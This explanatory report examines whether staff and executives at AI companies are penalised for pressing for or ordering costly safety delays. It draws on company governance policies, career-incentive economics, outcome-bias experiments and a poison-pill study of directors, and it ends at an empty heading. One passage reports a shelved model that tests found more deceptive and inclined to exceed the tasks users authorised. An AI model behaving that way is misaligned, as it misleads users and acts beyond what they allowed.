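# Career and Reputational Penalties for Costly Safety Precautions Inside AI Companies

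## What is a costly safety precaution, and what counts as a penalty for taking one?

A costly safety precaution is an act meant to reduce harm from an AI system at the expense of the company's time, money or competitive position. Examples include delaying a model, cancelling a release, and moving engineers from products to safeguards. The people inside the company who argue for the precaution or order it could also lose their jobs, shares or reputations. Researchers have studied versions of this problem for decades, among directors who resist takeovers and employees who report dangers, but the record at AI companies is short and much of it is disputed.

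In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company would delay training its next model. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data) would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is a long delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

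### Who can propose, order or block a delay

At an earlier stage, the same six weeks might be only a suggestion in a researcher's memo, which almost anyone can write. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a "Risk Report" on the company's models, colleagues criticise the draft, and at least 200 employees can see the final text without redactions, so a fairly large group is equipped to object. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rulebook for managing catastrophic risk, leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that Anthropic created to hold the company to its mission.

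Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires separate approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other AI systems already pose. The policy does not require their approval for waiting. An April 2026 clarification added that the company remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require a pause. A chief executive who wants a six-week pause can therefore order one, though the board, like any board, can replace the chief executive.

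OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides the work in a similar way. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI has also said that its leaders will brief a board committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. These arrangements date from 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of the company's approach.

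OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. A member who recommends an unwelcome delay therefore depends for reappointment on the people whose launch would be delayed. Leadership could easily penalize that member by not renewing the term, without dismissing anyone, though the arrangement doesn't show that this has ever happened.

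### Arguing for caution, ordering it, and telling outsiders

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised. If so, some people argued for a precaution and other people took it. Discussions of "punishing safety" tend to treat arguing for a precaution and taking one as the same thing, and often include whistleblowing too, although the risks and the law differ for each.

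Advocating a precaution means pressing for it inside the company. The advocate often loses, in which case the company bears no cost. A manager has power over the advocate, and their relationship is governed by employment law and whatever the company has promised in its own rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates "Misconduct", which the company's investigators look into, from "AI Safety Concerns", which they do not. When an employee escalates a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If a researcher asked for six weeks for a precaution and the right people listened and refused, the process has worked as designed and the researcher has nothing further to appeal.

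That is a reasonable enough way to manage, because people honestly disagree about risk, but it leaves the advocate with no one to accuse of wrongdoing. The anti-retaliation promise in the governance section of Anthropic's policy is limited in a similar way, because it covers staff who report that the company may have broken the policy. Someone who thinks the policy itself is too lax, and wants a delay it doesn't require, is making a different complaint. OpenAI words its promise more broadly, to cover anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention.

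Taking a precaution means ordering it, which only an executive or a board can do. An executive who orders a delay answers to the board, and directors answer to shareholders. Their decisions are governed by corporate law, particularly the duties that directors and officers owe to the company, and the legal risk is that a shareholder will claim the delay wasted the company's value. Protections for employees who speak up were not designed for executives or directors who order precautions.

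Whistleblower law comes into play when an employee reports a danger to outsiders, but much depends on who receives the report. The same memo could be a protected disclosure if sent to a regulator and a firing offence if sent to a reporter. OpenAI tells its staff that they may always go to a public authority without warning the company, and it mentions the California Attorney General's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. However, it lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct. In its appendix for the European Union, it explains that the law may protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time or when the employee reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger.

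One person may do more than one of these things. For example, a researcher might argue for a delay, be overruled, call a regulator, and later lose their job. What the law offers the researcher, and what the case is evidence of, depend on which act the employer was reacting to, and the parties often disagree about that.

### What counts as a penalty

A penalty is a loss of job, pay, influence, reputation or board seat that a person would not have suffered without the precaution. A lawsuit also counts, since even a successful defence takes time and harms the person's standing.

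| Penalty | Who imposes it | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The employer; for a chief executive, the board | Researchers, managers, executives |
| Loss of influence (fewer duties, a smaller team, no invitation to the meeting) | The employer | Safety staff and their managers |
| Lost pay or equity | The employer | Anyone whose shares or bonus the company can withhold |
| Damaged reputation | Other employers, investors, colleagues | Anyone whose part in the dispute becomes known |
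| Loss of a board seat | Shareholders, or whoever else appoints directors | Directors |
| Lawsuit | Shareholders or the employer sue; courts decide | Directors and officers; employees who disclose secrets |

Retaliation is a narrower category that covers only penalties an employer imposes because an employee raised a concern or took a protected action. If shareholders vote out a non-executive director (a board member whom the company does not employ) for backing a delay, the director has suffered a penalty but not retaliation in this sense. The same is true of a researcher whom a second company quietly declines to hire. Most legal protection for employees concerns retaliation, so it does not cover a fair part of the table.

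Loss of influence is probably the hardest penalty to observe. OpenAI counts reduced responsibilities and a pattern of deliberate isolation as retaliation, alongside dismissal and demotion, but it excludes honest feedback and performance management. Every employer needs that exception, but nearly every dispute will be about whether it applies. An employer that wants to get rid of an awkward safety researcher will give a pretext (a stated reason for dismissal that hides the real one), such as missed deadlines or poor teamwork.

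Sometimes, though, the stated reason is the real one. A researcher may have demanded three delays because of a badly built test, or copied confidential files with no legal protection for doing so. An executive may have stopped a launch without asking what that would achieve. Removing someone for poor judgment or misconduct does not count as punishing caution just because the poor judgment was about safety. The question is whether the company would have done the same to someone who made an equally bad mistake in the other direction, such as approving a release on equally thin evidence.

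A precaution's cost to the company is also separate from its cost to the person who orders it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Before its stock market listing, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the whole announcement. These costs to Anthropic don't show whether anyone there is worse off for having ordered the delay. The stock rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy it that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether outsiders can verify the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date. That is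 a fair doubt about how much this precaution cost, and it applies to most delays that companies announce themselves.

An employee can also face a penalty when the company bears no cost. If leadership rejects the researcher's memo, the company loses nothing, but the researcher may still be passed over for the next project. Share ownership makes the distinction less clear, because an executive who owns a lot of stock feels the company's loss personally and may hesitate for that reason. But a colleague who opposed the delay loses the same amount per share, so a bonus that the board withholds from the executive alone is much more clearly a penalty.

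### What would show that a penalty happened

A penalty is defined relative to what would otherwise have happened, so evidence of one has to include a comparison. It should compare people who took or urged a precaution with people who did not, matched by company, year, type of role, seniority and performance reviews before the dispute. Suppose 200 researchers press for delays and 30 of them (15%) have left a year later. If 15% of comparable researchers who kept quiet also left, the departures show no sign of a job penalty. If only 5% of the quiet researchers left, we would expect 10 departures among the 200, and the other 20 need explaining.

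Even then, the explanation might not be a penalty. People who speak up may be more restless, have better offers elsewhere, or already be on bad terms with their managers. The bias can also hide a real penalty. If staff expect punishment, the vulnerable ones stay silent and only the secure ones speak up, without being harmed. A company whose staff greatly fear punishment could show no measurable penalty because nobody there speaks up.

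In a single case the comparison has to be rougher. It helps to know whether the person's reviews got worse only after the dispute began, whether colleagues with the same faults kept their jobs, and whether the employer's reasons changed over time. Timing alone is weak evidence, because people tend to raise alarms during tense projects, which is also when companies reorganise teams.

Resignations and publicised dismissals cannot show how often people are penalised for pressing for a safety precaution. They include only the cases that somebody chose to make public, and they leave out the total number of people who pressed for a precaution, including those who won the argument and those who lost it and went back to work. A resignation is also ambiguous, because the person may have chosen to leave, felt pushed out, or found something better to do.

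Contracts have also hidden some cases. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* describes complaints in 2024 that OpenAI had asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) tied to their shares. OpenAI said it would release past employees from them. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but said staff might still fear being fired and sued. In June 2024, current and former AI company staff published the "Right to Warn" letter, in which, according to TechRepublic, they asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to create an anonymous route for concerns. The US senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to OpenAI, worried that its agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage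 people from raising safety concerns in public. Because silence and publicity both distort the count, the public cases could make penalties look either more or less common than they are.

AI companies are better placed than outsiders to find out whether people who raise safety concerns are penalized. Anthropic's board, for example, receives quarterly updates on reports that the company may have broken its own policy. If a company published how many people raised concerns, and how their positions a year later compared with those of similar colleagues, that would be better evidence than another dozen resignation letters. It would still not be enough to measure penalties for chief executives and directors, because only a handful of them have ever delayed a frontier model. This is one reason to look at directors who adopted takeover defences, a group large enough to compare with others.

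### Good faith and safe harbours

Good faith means acting honestly and for the purpose claimed, whether or not the decision proves right. Any protection for precautions needs a standard like this, because a successful precaution usually has no visible result. If the model turns out harmless after the six-week delay, nobody can say whether the delay was wasted. OpenAI asks for a reasonable belief as well as honesty, so a sincere but wildly unreasonable alarm would not meet its standard. It also withdraws protection from people who raise concerns they know to be false.

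Four companies told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that their whistleblowing policies protect good-faith reports without requiring certainty (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Outsiders can check these answers only if the policy is public. AIWI, a group that advises AI insiders on raising concerns, noted in its assessment of OpenAI's 2026 policy that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs.

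A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields someone from liability if they meet stated conditions. In the case of the six-week delay, it might say that directors who order a pause in good faith, after reading a written risk assessment, are not liable to shareholders for the lost revenue. Lawmakers could write a similar rule to protect the researcher who sends the assessment to a regulator from lawsuits.

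Two questions remain. Do people in AI companies who argue for costly precautions, order them or report dangers lose jobs, pay, influence, reputation or board seats that comparable people keep? If they do, how much would a safe harbour for good-faith safety decisions help, given that most of the losses in the table never come before a court?

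## Why might a worthwhile precaution harm the person who takes it?

Suppose a manager holds back a model for six weeks because testers think it could help someone design a weapon. Everyone in the company can see the launch slip, a customer sign with a rival, and revenue for the quarter come in low. If the delay prevents an accident, nobody sees that benefit, and nobody can be sure the accident would have happened without the delay. The manager's record therefore looks the same whether they were right to delay or panicked.

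Observers then have to guess whether a manager is prudent or timid, and the guess tends to hurt the prudent one. In an invented example, half of all managers are prudent and delay only the one launch in ten that is dangerous, while the other half are timid and delay every second launch. Timid managers then account for five of every six delays. An observer who sees a delay but can't judge the danger should therefore raise the chance that the manager is timid from 50% to 83%, even if the manager was prudent and right to delay. Reading the test results would help, but a recruiter at another company will never see them, and a board member may not have the training to interpret them.

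### How employers judge managers

This matters because pay and promotion depend on what observers believe. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that large companies can work even when the people who run them don't own them, because managers have careers to look after. Employers treat a manager's past successes and failures as information about talent, so a bad year may lower the manager's future pay even if it doesn't affect this year's salary. They also use the share price to judge managers. Because outside employers look at how the whole company did, every manager's prospects depend partly on the other managers. A delay that makes the company look slow therefore slightly harms every manager's prospects, which gives colleagues a personal reason to resent it.

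Fama applied the same reasoning to non-executive directors, whose future board seats depend on how well they seem to have supervised the executives. To see whether unpopular decisions do harm these directors' careers, researchers have since studied those who adopted a poison pill (a takeover defence that makes buying a company without its board's consent very expensive).

For Fama all this was good news, since it gives managers a reason to serve shareholders without constant supervision. But it works only as far as visible results reflect what the manager did for the company. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, examined that condition in a mathematical model of what economists call career concerns, meaning the effect of today's work on tomorrow's reputation. In the basic version, a manager's result is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total. They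 compare it with the result they expected and revise their opinion:

new estimate of talent = old estimate + k × (actual result − expected result)

The weight k lies between 0 and 1. It is large when employers know little about the manager's talent and small when results depend mostly on luck. If talent varies between managers as much as luck does, k is one half, and employers attribute half of any shortfall to the manager. An employer who knew what a precaution was worth would add that value back to the results before judging the manager, but one who doesn't know sees a shortfall. The weight also shrinks as a manager's track record grows, so a newly promoted product head risks more by delaying a launch than a founder with ten years of good results.

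Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm a company, depending on how closely the manager's gains in reputation follow the company's financial gains. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some errors in the mathematics, but the results stayed qualitatively the same. When a manager takes a worthwhile precaution, the company gains on average, but the manager's reputation may suffer.

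### Judging decisions by how they turn out

The model assumes that employers draw sound statistical inferences. Real people also show outcome bias: they judge a decision by its result even when they already know everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on this bias. In one, 20 undergraduates read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician decided on a bypass operation. The operation would raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students who were asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but all seven had shown the bias.

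Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, showed each of them only one version, and published their analysis plan in advance. People rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. After a failure, they also rated a physician who had chosen for the patient lower (0.45) than a patient who had made the same choice (0.90). Managers at AI companies, like the physician, take risks on behalf of other people.

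Careers depend more on what others expect from a person in the future. When Baron and Hershey asked people to predict a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, a good outcome raised the prediction by only about 3.4 points, and in 62% of the comparisons it made no difference. The effect on trust looked stronger. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between decks of cards on behalf of them both. After the classmate won twice, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less.

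The experiment with money is the closest to a cancelled launch. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and 40 people rated his choice from −30 to 30. When he took the certain $200, they rated his choice 15.1 on average if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. So people do give credit for avoiding a loss when they know that the loss would have happened, but after a cancelled launch, usually nobody can tell them that.

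The same data are evidence that people don't simply look down on caution. When the man gambled and won, he scored 7.5, less than when he played safe, even though the gamble was worth $40 more on average. In a medical case, people also rated a physician who ordered a cancer test well above one who skipped it. Skipping the test was the right decision, because even a positive result would have left cancer too unlikely to justify treatment. But these raters lost nothing from the careful choice, whereas a board that reviews a delay has just lost revenue because of it.

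Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is evidence of a decision's quality when the observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Boards and recruiters are usually in that position, so part of the penalty would remain even if nobody were biased.

### Why prevention goes unrewarded

Companies can build the same problem into their promotions. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on about a decade of research into why companies' attempts to improve how they work usually fail. Repenning and Sterman conducted more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors, chemicals and oil, using interviews, observation, company records and performance data, and built a simulation of what they saw.

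"Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", a paper whose title quotes an engineer at a car company, attributes the harm mostly to timing. If a plant skips maintenance, output rises immediately because the machines keep running, and the breakdowns come months later. If it does more maintenance, output falls first and recovers later, so a manager judged during the dip looks like a failure. Meanwhile, the neglected machines cause emergencies, and the company promotes the people who resolve them. One project leader told the researchers that the company's culture "rewards the heroes" and attributed their own rise to it. Over the years, these people fill senior management and favour others like themselves. Staff also learn to hide problems, and engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

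Preventive maintenance can make a plant's results look worse before they improve. After BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began a preventive maintenance programme in 1994, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in six months. Managers had played a simulation game that prepared them for this, and they continued the programme. It eventually produced $43 million a year in new value, at a cost of $320,000 a year. At Du Pont, maintenance costs fell by 20% on average in the plants that adopted a similar programme and rose by 7% in 23 comparable plants that didn't.

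Repenning and Sterman studied maintenance and product development and didn't count promotions, so their evidence that rescuers were promoted faster is what people in the companies told them. The benefits of prevention are also easier to see with pumps than with AI models. Lima's pumps failed more than 640 times in 1991 and 131 times in 1998, so anyone could see that the maintenance had worked. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a model didn't cause, so a manager who delays a model may go through the dip without a visible recovery.

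Elected politicians face a similar problem. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though, by the paper's estimate, a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Newer research, described in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), disputes the usual reading that voters prefer relief. That research found that Americans do support candidates who put prevention first. These findings may be compatible, since candidates who campaign on prevention tell voters about it, while most voters never hear about preparedness spending in a budget.

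### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a delay would cost a company $100 million and remove a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss. Removing that risk is worth $200 million on average, so the delay leaves the company $100 million better off.

The manager who makes the decision faces different costs from the company. If the manager delays, they have a 10% chance of losing $1 million through a missed bonus, a stalled promotion or a dismissal, for an expected cost of $100,000. If they don't delay, they have a 2% chance of an accident that costs them $3 million, for an expected cost of $60,000. A manager who thinks only about their own money would therefore choose not to delay, which saves them $40,000 on average but leaves the company $100 million worse off on average.

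The manager's incentives differ from the company's because the manager bears a larger share of the loss from delaying than of the expected loss from going ahead. The manager's expected loss from delaying is 0.1% of what the delay costs the company, while their expected loss from going ahead is only 0.03% of the company's. One person can lose only so much, whether the accident costs $10 billion or $100 billion.

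Fairly small changes reverse the result:

| Situation | Expected personal cost of delaying | Expected personal cost of not delaying | Manager prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $100,000 | $60,000 | Not to delay |
| A near miss shows that the risk is 5%, not 2% | $100,000 | $150,000 | To delay |
| Personal blame raises the loss after an accident from $3 million to $6 million | $100,000 | $120,000 | To delay |
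| Employers and customers value caution, so the chance of a penalty for delaying falls from 10% to 5% | $50,000 | $60,000 | To delay |

A known near miss probably helps the manager more than the table suggests, because the manager can also show it to the board as evidence. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, it could point to internal test results, which are much easier to defend than a general worry.

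Personal blame is a less precise tool. In the example, the manager chooses to delay once their own loss from an accident exceeds $5 million. But if that loss were $60 million, the manager would also delay a launch with only a 0.2% risk of an accident, spending $100 million of the company's money to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. Heavy blame can also give people a reason not to look for problems.

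A safe harbour would reduce only the part of the $1 million that comes from lawsuits.

The example leaves out conscience, which is a serious omission because the gap is only $40,000, and plenty of people would give up that much to avoid risking the safety of others. It also leaves out fear of ruin. Someone who would find losing $3 million more than five times as bad as losing $1 million would also delay. Timing, however, discourages delay, because the penalty arrives within months, while the accident may come years later, after the manager has left.

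### What is different at AI companies

People at AI companies often hold a lot of shares in their employer, which can make them either more or less willing to take a precaution. Suppose the manager in the example owns 0.1% of the company. The delay lowers the value of that stake by $100,000 but also removes an expected loss of $200,000. If the manager has to keep the shares until the danger has passed, the total expected cost is $200,000 for delaying and $260,000 for going ahead, so the manager delays. If the manager can sell soon after the launch, at a price that ignores the risk, delaying still costs $200,000 but going ahead costs only $60,000, and the manager has a stronger incentive to go ahead than without any shares. The rules on when staff may sell could therefore matter as much as the size of their stakes. However, even long-held shares reflect only harm to the company, and a serious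 AI accident could mostly hurt other people.

Competition makes delay more damaging to a company. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all three then at OpenAI, argued that a company loses more by being cautious where being first brings an advantage, such as customers who find it hard to switch or early access to scarce talent and hardware. Even if the race has no finish line, every delay sets a company back when its rivals are close and each wants to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues also acknowledged that first movers don't always win, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that happens, a delay harms the company less than it appears to.

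Rivals also affect how people judge the manager. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they themselves know. A shared mistake can be put down to bad luck, so a manager who errs alone is more likely to be blamed for bad judgment. If three companies release similar models and a fourth holds back, the manager at the fourth risks that blame. If the rivals' models then cause no trouble, observers may wrongly assume that they have seen what would have happened without the delay. The models differ, and even a launch with a 2% chance of disaster will usually go fine.

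Experts also disagree about how large the risks are, which may be the hardest problem to solve. In the example, the delay is worth its cost only if the chance of the loss is above 1%. A manager who puts the chance at 2% thinks the delay gained the company $100 million on average, while a board member who puts it at 0.5% thinks it wasted $50 million. Waiting to see what happens barely helps settle the disagreement. If the company launched and nothing went wrong, both would have expected that result, the manager with 98% confidence and the board member with 99.5%. If the company delays and fixes the problem, neither learns whether the loss would have happened. The board member may then sincerely mark the manager down for poor judgment, and the manager will sincerely believe the penalty was for being cautious.

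### Reasons to expect caution to pay

Much of this argument assumes that nobody rewards caution, which may be wrong. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect a reputation for safe development to help a company attract the best staff and the most customers, and to limit the damage if one of its models is involved in a serious incident. They cite surveys in which most people worry about AI risks and support safety work. They reason from incentives and didn't measure hiring or sales.

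Askell and colleagues describe how companies are normally rewarded for caution. Customers who can tell which products are safe pay less for unsafe ones, unsafe products damage a company's reputation, and accidents bring lawsuits and regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a selfish reason to be careful. They also point out that many people in companies care about what their products do. But customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, just as passengers can't inspect the software in an aeroplane, so a careful company may struggle to prove that it deserves a higher price.

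Even when caution helps a company, the person who ordered or argued for it may not benefit. Customers who trust a company because it once delayed a model rarely know who proposed the delay, but the colleagues who missed their sales targets do. A delay that the company never announces doesn't improve its outside reputation. A researcher who becomes known for pressing for delays may find it easier to get a job at a company that advertises its caution, but harder at one that advertises its speed. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so the researcher's prospects depend heavily on how many of them want to hire cautious people.

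## What happens to directors who adopt costly takeover defences?

Very few people have delayed a frontier AI model, but more than 5,000 non-executive directors have served on the boards of American companies that adopted a poison pill. Their careers can be used to test Fama's idea that directors who seem to let shareholders down suffer for it in the market for directors. Poison pills are useful for this test because their adoption dates are known and because people disagree about whether they benefit shareholders, much as people disagree about safety delays.

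### How a poison pill works

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each. A hostile bidder, one trying to buy the company against its board's wishes, pays $200 million for 20 million of them. If this crosses the poison pill's threshold, the board can give every other shareholder one new share for each they own. The company then has 180 million shares, the bidder's stake has shrunk from 20% to 11%, and the shares that cost $200 million are worth about $111 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Redemption Mechanisms in Poison Pills* (2023) calls this the exchange feature. The alternative, the flip-in feature, lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a large discount, which dilutes the bidder in much the same way.

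No sensible bidder accepts a loss like that. But the board can cancel the pill, so the bidder has to negotiate with the directors or persuade shareholders to elect new ones.

Directors may use this power to hold out for a better price, which helps shareholders, or to keep their own seats and the managers' jobs, which usually doesn't. Outsiders can't easily tell which they are doing. In their 2019 summary of an early draft, *The Consequences to Directors of Deploying Poison Pills*, Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry describe three camps among researchers. The first thinks pills protect managers at shareholders' expense. The second thinks they improve the company or the price a buyer eventually pays. The third thinks adopting a pill hardly matters, because any company without one could adopt one at short notice.

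The debate over takeover defences continues. *The Rise of Anti-Activist Poison Pills* (Eldar, Kirmse and Wittry, 2026) studied pills aimed at activist investors, who buy a stake to press for changes. Companies that adopted these pills faced fewer interventions than comparable companies under similar pressure, and were less likely to cut investment or buy back shares. Whether that benefited shareholders depends on whether the investment was worth making.

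### What Delaware courts allow

Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, have allowed pills since the Delaware Supreme Court's *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc* (1985). The board of Household, a financial company, voted 14 to 2 in August 1984 to adopt a pill as a precaution against future raiders. If someone bought Household and merged it into another company, this early version let Household's shareholders buy $200 of the buyer's stock for $100. John Moran, a Household director who also chaired its largest shareholder and had been discussing a buyout, sued to stop the plan and lost.

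A board that adopts a pill still has to defend it under the Unocal test, named after another 1985 case. As McCormick (2021) explained in *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation*, directors must show that they had reasonable grounds, after investigating in good faith, for believing that the company faced a threat, and that the pill was a reasonable response to it. This test is more demanding than the business judgment rule, which applies to most board decisions.

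The Williams case concerned a pipeline company whose share price fell by about 55% in the first months of 2020. Its board adopted a pill with a 5% trigger, when 76% of pills had a threshold between 15% and 20%. The directors wanted to keep activist investors away, though they knew of none targeting the company. Most of them admitted that they hadn't read the plan's key features before the lawsuit began. McCormick, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ordered the company to stop using the pill because it went too far, although the court accepted that the board had investigated reasonably and in good faith, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in November 2021, according to BLB&G (2021), a law firm on the winning side.

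Nancy Buese, a Williams director, testified that the board adopted the pill despite the "risk that shareholders could vote out a director". Pills had become rare by then. According to a presentation to the board, public companies had 55 active pills at the end of 2019, down from 946 ten years earlier. Many companies instead keep a draft ready and adopt it only if they feel threatened, so a board that adopts a pill stands out.

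### Comparing Dale Pond with Ron Tysoe

*The Consequences to Directors for Deploying Poison Pills* (Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry, 2024) examines whether directors are penalised for adopting poison pills. It follows 29,242 non-executive directors at 4,515 American companies from 2003 to 2020. The sample includes 856 new pills and 249,879 observations, each covering one director at one company in one year. The detailed figures come from the November 2024 revision. *Management Science* published the paper in 2026, and the published abstract reports the same findings.

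Companies often adopt pills when they are doing badly, and directors of struggling companies tend to lose their seats anyway, so simply comparing directors at companies with and without pills would mislead. Johnson and colleagues instead compared directors who served together on one board but also sat on others, where only one of them had been involved in adopting a pill. For example, Dale Pond and Ron Tysoe both sat on the board of Scripps Networks Interactive, which did not adopt a pill in 2011. Pond was also a director of Family Dollar Stores when it adopted one that year, while none of Tysoe's other boards did. The study compares what happened next to the two men, and does the same across the whole sample. A bad year at Scripps would have affected them both, so it can't explain why one fared worse. The statistical model also allows for lasting differences between the two directors, such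 as one being more popular with shareholders.

| Outcome for a non-executive director | Usual level | Change with each pill, broad comparison | Change with each pill, strictest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at least one board during the year | 10.8% | +2.9 points | +4.7 points |
| Joins at least one new board the next year | 18.7% | −2.7 points | −2.8 points |
| Share of votes in favour at board elections | 94% | −1.2 points | −0.5 points |

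The broad comparison compares directors with their own past and their companies' averages, adjusting for factors such as company size and profits. The Pond and Tysoe comparison is the strictest. About 11 in 100 directors leave at least one board in an ordinary year, rising to between 14 and 16 in 100 with one more poison pill on their record.

Johnson and colleagues summarise the rise in departures as 2 to 4 percentage points a year, which is somewhat cautious because the estimates in their main table run from 2.9 to 6.2. They put the fall in new appointments at 1.4 to 4.0 points.

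The loss of votes is too small to remove directors, who nearly always win their elections. A recommendation against a director from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, lowers the director's support by about 19 percentage points, and adopting a poison pill lowers it by far less. If directors who adopt pills are being pushed out, it mostly happens before the ballot, when boards decide whom to nominate and directors decide whether to stand again.

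Some of these directors probably leave by choice. The rise in departures is about 50% larger among older directors, who have less to gain from staying and may not want the arguments that come with a poison pill. Johnson and colleagues accept that voluntary departures explain part of the increase, but they think most of it reflects lower demand for these directors. The fall in new appointments fits that view, although directors who are tired of board work would also join fewer boards.

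Among directors with no poison pills on their record, 18.9% join a new board in a given year, compared with 11.6% of those with one pill and 8.7% of those with two. More than half of the 7.3-point gap between no pills and one disappears in the strictest comparison, so the raw figures overstate the pill's effect. Raw comparisons could similarly overstate the career penalty for people who leave AI companies after a safety dispute.

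All three effects also shrink almost to nothing by three years after the pill's adoption. Johnson and colleagues suggest that some of the directors have left the market by then, and that other boards have learned more about the rest.

### Is it the pill or the trouble around it?

Comparing Pond with Tysoe accounts for trouble at Scripps, but not for trouble at Family Dollar, which would have affected only Pond's reputation. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared pills that companies adopted after a good year for their shares with those adopted after a poor one. The penalties were about the same. They also looked at the 647 pills that companies adopted with no sign of a bid, a hostile hedge fund or a fight over board seats. Directors faced penalties after these pills too, so the penalty isn't just a side effect of a takeover battle.

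They also conclude that poison pills hurt directors most when adopted with no bid or rumour of one. That conclusion is less secure, because they measure each effect per standard deviation (a statistical unit of spread), and common events have a larger standard deviation than rare ones. These pills outnumber those adopted amid a bid or rumour by five to one, so some of the difference may come from the units.

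The departure figures also don't establish that the penalty follows directors to their other boards, because the study records whether a director left *any* board that year. If Pond had left Family Dollar and stayed at Scripps, Pond would still have counted as a departure in the comparison with Tysoe. Many of the extra departures may therefore be from the companies that adopted the pills. The study records votes separately for each company, so the voting evidence doesn't have this problem, and it shows an effect of half a percentage point on other boards.

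Johnson and colleagues also examined how share prices reacted when directors died. When a director resigns, the share price may also reflect whatever prompted the resignation. A death is usually nobody's decision, so the price reaction is a cleaner measure of how investors valued the director compared with a likely replacement. Over the seven trading days around the news, relative to what the market's movements would predict, shares fell by an average of 1.83% when the director had no poison pill on their record and rose by an average of 0.81% when the director had one.

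Some of those deaths followed long illnesses that investors may have known about. Among sudden deaths the gap was wider, with share prices falling 1.20% for directors without a pill and rising 2.86% for directors with one. But only 15 pill directors died suddenly, so a couple of unusual companies could move the average. The results also changed between drafts. In the 2019 summary, the deaths of directors without pills had no effect on share prices on average. The gap between the two groups, which is what matters for the argument, appears in both versions. Even so, a rise in the share price may not reflect what investors thought of the director. If the company still had its pill, they might have thought that a takeover had become more likely.

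### Why costlier pills bring larger penalties

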